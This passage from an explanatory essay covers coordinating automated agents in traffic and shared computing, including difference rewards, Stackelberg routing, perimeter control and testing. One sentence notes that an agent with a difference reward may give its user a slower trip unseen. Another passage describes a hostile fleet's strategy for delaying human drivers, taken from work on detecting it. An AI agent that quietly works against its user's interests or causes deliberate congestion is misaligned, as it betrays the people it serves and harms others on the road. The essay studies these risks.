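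The car's reward is therefore minus the sum of its own travel time and the marginal-cost toll. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe tolls as a special case of replacing each agent's goal with a better one. They call the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. The idea dates from their work at NASA in 1999.

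An agent can't change the second term of the formula, because that term leaves the agent out. Any choice that raises its reward therefore raises the system score by the same amount. A reward equal to the whole system score would also have this property, but the agent's contribution would be hard to detect among everyone else's. In the example, total travel time is thousands of minutes, and one car's switch changes it by about 30. The altruistic vehicles in Csömör probably had the same problem. Subtracting the score the system would have without the agent removes most of the noise from other agents' choices.

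Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks. Routers that sent each packet along the lowest-cost path had costs up to 32 percent higher than routers that learned from an approximate difference reward. The learning routers almost always avoided Braess's paradox, even though the other routers had better information about the network.

### Why the difference reward is hard to estimate

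The score without the agent can't be observed, so it has to be calculated. This is easy if delay depends only on how many agents make the same choice and the formula is known. In an example from *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, agents choose a night of the week to go out, and each needs to know only the attendance on its own night. The calculation is harder on a road network, where removing one car can change which other cars get through a light, and that in turn affects traffic elsewhere.

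A designer with a good simulator can measure an agent's contribution by rerunning the simulation without that agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) did this with eight simulated fire crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The program could return to any moment and replay one step with the same random events but without one agent's work. The table shows how much burned after training with each of four kinds of feedback, on a scale where lower is better.

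| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Reward for work on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Same team reward for everyone | 26.6% |
| Contribution estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

The replayed difference reward beat each of the others in all eight pairs of runs. The neural network's failure is more worrying, because most real systems can't be replayed and would have to rely on an estimate like the network's. Its predictions explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the team's results, but the credit it gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Half of the teams trained on its estimates also got stuck on fixed behaviour, though correcting that did not make them better than teams with a shared reward.

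The main difficulty in measuring an agent's contribution is luck. When Moghaddasi replayed a step with different random events, the variance of the measured contribution rose 934-fold, and nearly half of the measurements wrongly indicated that an agent's work had made the fire worse. A city would have the same trouble if it measured a car's effect by comparing Monday with the car to Tuesday without it, because too many other things change between the two days.

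However, the method has worked outside simulation. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) trained tiny robots to move objects together. There, difference rewards led to faster learning and better results than a team reward, which also rewards robots that contribute little. The method may suit language-model agents even better, since a designer can restore a text conversation exactly and run it again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) similarly compares a joint result with the result after removing one agent.

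All these agents work for a single team. An agent with a difference reward will sometimes give its own user a slower trip because that helps strangers more than it hurts the user. The user may never find out, or may find out and switch to a competitor.

### Steering some of the traffic

A city may not need every driver's cooperation. In Stackelberg routing, a leader chooses routes for a compliant share of the traffic, accounting for how everyone else will respond. In the two-road example, the leader would send the compliant cars down the wide road.

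| Compliant share | Minutes for compliant cars | Minutes for the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Half of the cars must comply to reach the system optimum, but the first quarter brings three quarters of the gain. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) calculated that the full optimum requires between 13 and 53 percent of traffic to comply, depending on the road network. The calculation assumes that the leader, who routes the compliant cars, knows where everyone is going and how delay on each road depends on traffic. It also assumes that the other drivers settle into an equilibrium. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) studies the case where the compliant cars are automated and can also drive closer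 together.

The table also shows why a fleet owner might refuse. The compliant cars never get a faster trip, while everyone else does. Passengers would notice that the robotaxi takes an hour while a neighbour's car takes half an hour.

A large fleet would move the network partway to the optimum in its own interest, because it counts the delay its cars cause one another. Suppose one company owns half of the cars and wants the shortest average trip for its passengers. It would send half of its fleet down the wide road, which would cut the trip on the short road to 45 minutes and the company's average from 60 minutes to 52.5. Sending the rest of its fleet down the wide road too would bring the network to the optimum but put the company's average back to 60. The city would have to require that last step or pay the company to take it, perhaps out of toll revenue.

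Anyone who can steer half of the traffic can also use it to do damage. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) works out the best strategy for a hostile fleet that wants to delay human drivers on two routes. The fleet puts all its vehicles on one route, chosen at random each time so that drivers can't learn to avoid it, and travel times vary widely as a result.

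### Holding traffic at the edge

Perimeter control works without changing what anybody wants. It relies on a pattern that researchers have measured in Yokohama and elsewhere. As cars enter a district, more trips finish each minute until the number of cars reaches a critical level. Beyond that, the cars get in each other's way and fewer trips finish.

Suppose a district can finish 100 trips a minute with 5,000 cars inside, and one fewer for every 75 cars beyond that. For an hour, 110 cars a minute want to enter. If the signals let them all in, the district holds about 920 extra cars after the hour and finishes only 88 trips a minute. If signals at the border admit 100 a minute, 600 cars are waiting outside by then, but the district still finishes 100 trips a minute. Fewer people are stuck, and the queue clears sooner once demand falls. Even some of the drivers who waited at the border arrive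 earlier.

Tsitsokas and colleagues measured the effect in their Barcelona simulation, where the border signals adjusted every 90 seconds to the number of cars in each of three districts. The table shows how total travel time changed compared with fixed signals, including in versions that add max-pressure control.

| Control | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter control alone | −0.5% | −7.6% |
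| Max-pressure at every junction | −10.6% | −0.2% |
| Max-pressure at a selected quarter | −18.8% | −3.4% |
| Perimeter control and max-pressure everywhere | −17.2% | −16.3% |
| Perimeter control and max-pressure at a selected quarter | −16.6% | −15.6% |

At high demand, using max-pressure at every junction helped a lot when signals also protected the border, but barely helped without them. At medium demand, there was little need for the border signals, and combining them with max-pressure at the selected quarter of junctions made travel slightly slower.

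The controller needs a count of the cars inside the district and a good target for that number. The target changes, because better signals within the district raise the number of cars it can handle. The simulation gave the controllers perfect data. On real streets, the main risk is the queues at the border, which can block drivers who aren't going to the district. The queues also favour people who already live inside it.

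The same idea would suit the shared computing budget, where tokens spent on an unfinished job are wasted. A queue that started a job only when enough tokens remained to finish it would avoid this waste, but it would still need a way to order the jobs.

### For and against a central coordinator

A coordinator can make that decision because it sees every request at once. It did better than separate agents in all four settings that Paliskara and Namchittai tested, at least before the researchers improved the instructions.

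To do this, the coordinator needs information that users may not want to share. The clinic's coordinator received every caller's medical details, and a route coordinator would have everyone's destination. Psarou and colleagues doubt that the benefit is worth the loss of privacy. In their simulation, centralized control saved at most a few days of learning in some cases and gave the worst travel times in another.

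A coordinator is also a single point of failure. Wolpert and Tumer warn that network managers who dictate choices to other agents can make a system brittle and hard to expand. The robotaxis in San Francisco stopped during the power cut partly because they all depended on the same remote staff. Separate agents also fail, but usually not all at once unless they share a model or an information source.

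It also matters whose interests the coordinator serves. In the overnight computing scenario, some users' jobs have to be dropped. A lab manager can reasonably tell an agent to drop them, because the budget belongs to the lab. The situation would be different if the coordinator belonged to one of the competing users or to a company that sells priority, and users whose jobs were dropped would see only that they had not run.

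A shared rule may provide much of the benefit of a central coordinator while being less powerful. In the release scenarios, teams with a common order of priority did about as well as the coordinator, or better, with or without a team lead. A public ranking, a price or a limit on entry is also centralized, but it requires far less private information than a program that makes every decision, and users can read the rule and object to it. Such a rule seems the better starting point where agents work for people who don't trust one another. A coordinator makes more sense inside one organization, with a fallback for when it breaks down.

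### How much variety helps

When agents crowd together because they think alike, the simplest way to make them choose differently is a coin toss. Coin tosses would have done better than the GPT agents did in the two-road game, and distinct numbers helped some models on the two servers. But the odds have to suit the network, so equal odds work for two identical roads but not for servers of different sizes.

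Giving agents different information can have a similar effect, though it's hard to predict how much. Ezaki and colleagues calculated that if they warned 12 of 50 agents, and each group behaved as it did when all agents got the same message, traffic would average four percentage points from an even split between the roads. They measured 13 points. The agents also reacted to the traffic that the mixture of messages produced, but the mixture still worked better than either message alone.

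More information did not reliably shorten trips. Adding yesterday's travel times to the simple tip about the less crowded road raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, and all five groups began to swing between the roads. Adding the same numbers to the warning cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 86. A city that added travel times to its traffic app might therefore make trips longer or shorter.

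Variety also makes an app's decisions harder to account for. If an app sends two neighbours different ways, one of them will have a slower trip and may ask why. It is honest to answer that the program chose at random, and the choice is fair if the luck evens out over time. Giving users different information is harder to defend, because the app would have to tell some of them less than it knows. Randomness also makes faults harder to reproduce, though a designer can reduce that problem by recording the random number behind each decision.

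### Testing before and during a rollout

These difficulties are a reason to test populations of agents, since a single agent can look sensible while a group of them fails. Psarou and colleagues saw no trouble with one learning vehicle, but failures began with three to five. A useful test therefore adds agents gradually until they reach the share expected in use, and includes people who can react. Such tests are practical with language models. The main two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues took 118,000 model decisions, each a short answer from a small model.

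The same researchers recommend treating every message to the agents as a change that needs its own test. One added sentence lengthened their agents' trips by half an hour each, with no change to the model. A company that tests each new model but edits its prompts without testing the edits would miss this kind of effect.

A simulation can't show how real drivers or customers will respond, so the next step is a staged rollout with a comparison group. That group should usually be in another city or on a separate network, because a new system also affects people who share the roads but don't use it. After New York introduced its toll, speeds rose by 11 percent in the toll zone and by 6.4 percent on the roads most used to reach it. An analyst who used those roads as the comparison would have credited the toll with less than half of its effect on speeds in the zone.

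The length of a trial also affects the measured gain. Cook and colleagues found a 15 percent gain in the first four months and 10 percent after that, probably because some drivers came back once they noticed the roads were faster. A four-month trial would have overstated the lasting gain. Other changes made at the same time can also distort the results. While the toll was new, New York's fire department told ambulance crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have shortened trips anyway. Chikish and colleagues had to base their comparison on the boundary of the toll zone to separate the two effects.

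Evaluations should report results by type of user, because an average can hide which users are worse off. In the mixed groups with 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's. Had those agents been working for paying customers, the customers would have had good reason to complain. On a real road, the groups might be automated cars, human drivers, buses and ambulances, and people who live along the roads that receive diverted traffic.

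Somebody also needs the power to pause the system, and a threshold agreed in advance that triggers the pause. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests for remote help had surged. By then, cars were already standing at intersections, and stopping new trips could not clear them. A plan for pausing the system has to cover getting the vehicles off the road. Reversing a bad change may not help immediately either. When Ezaki and colleagues withdrew the warning, the jam first moved to the other road and took a few days to ease.

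### What regulators require and what they can't see

Existing rules for automated cars mostly concern individual vehicles or companies. The United Nations regulation of 2020, for example, sets a minimum gap but doesn't require string stability. California's transport regulator collects robotaxi mileage with and without passengers, and after the power cut it received Waymo's count of stops lasting two minutes or more.

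Those records omit most of the data needed to test for degradation, such as the speed of the surrounding traffic. A regulator also can't easily tell from traffic alone whether a fleet's cars are choosing routes separately or following a common plan. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* tries to determine this from outside the fleet.

For software agents, even basic counts would be useful. The operator of a shared server or booking system could report how many of its users are agents, how many of those agents run on the same model, and how often one user's agent cancels another's work. People can't easily judge how many users are agents, as the guesses in the two-road game showed.
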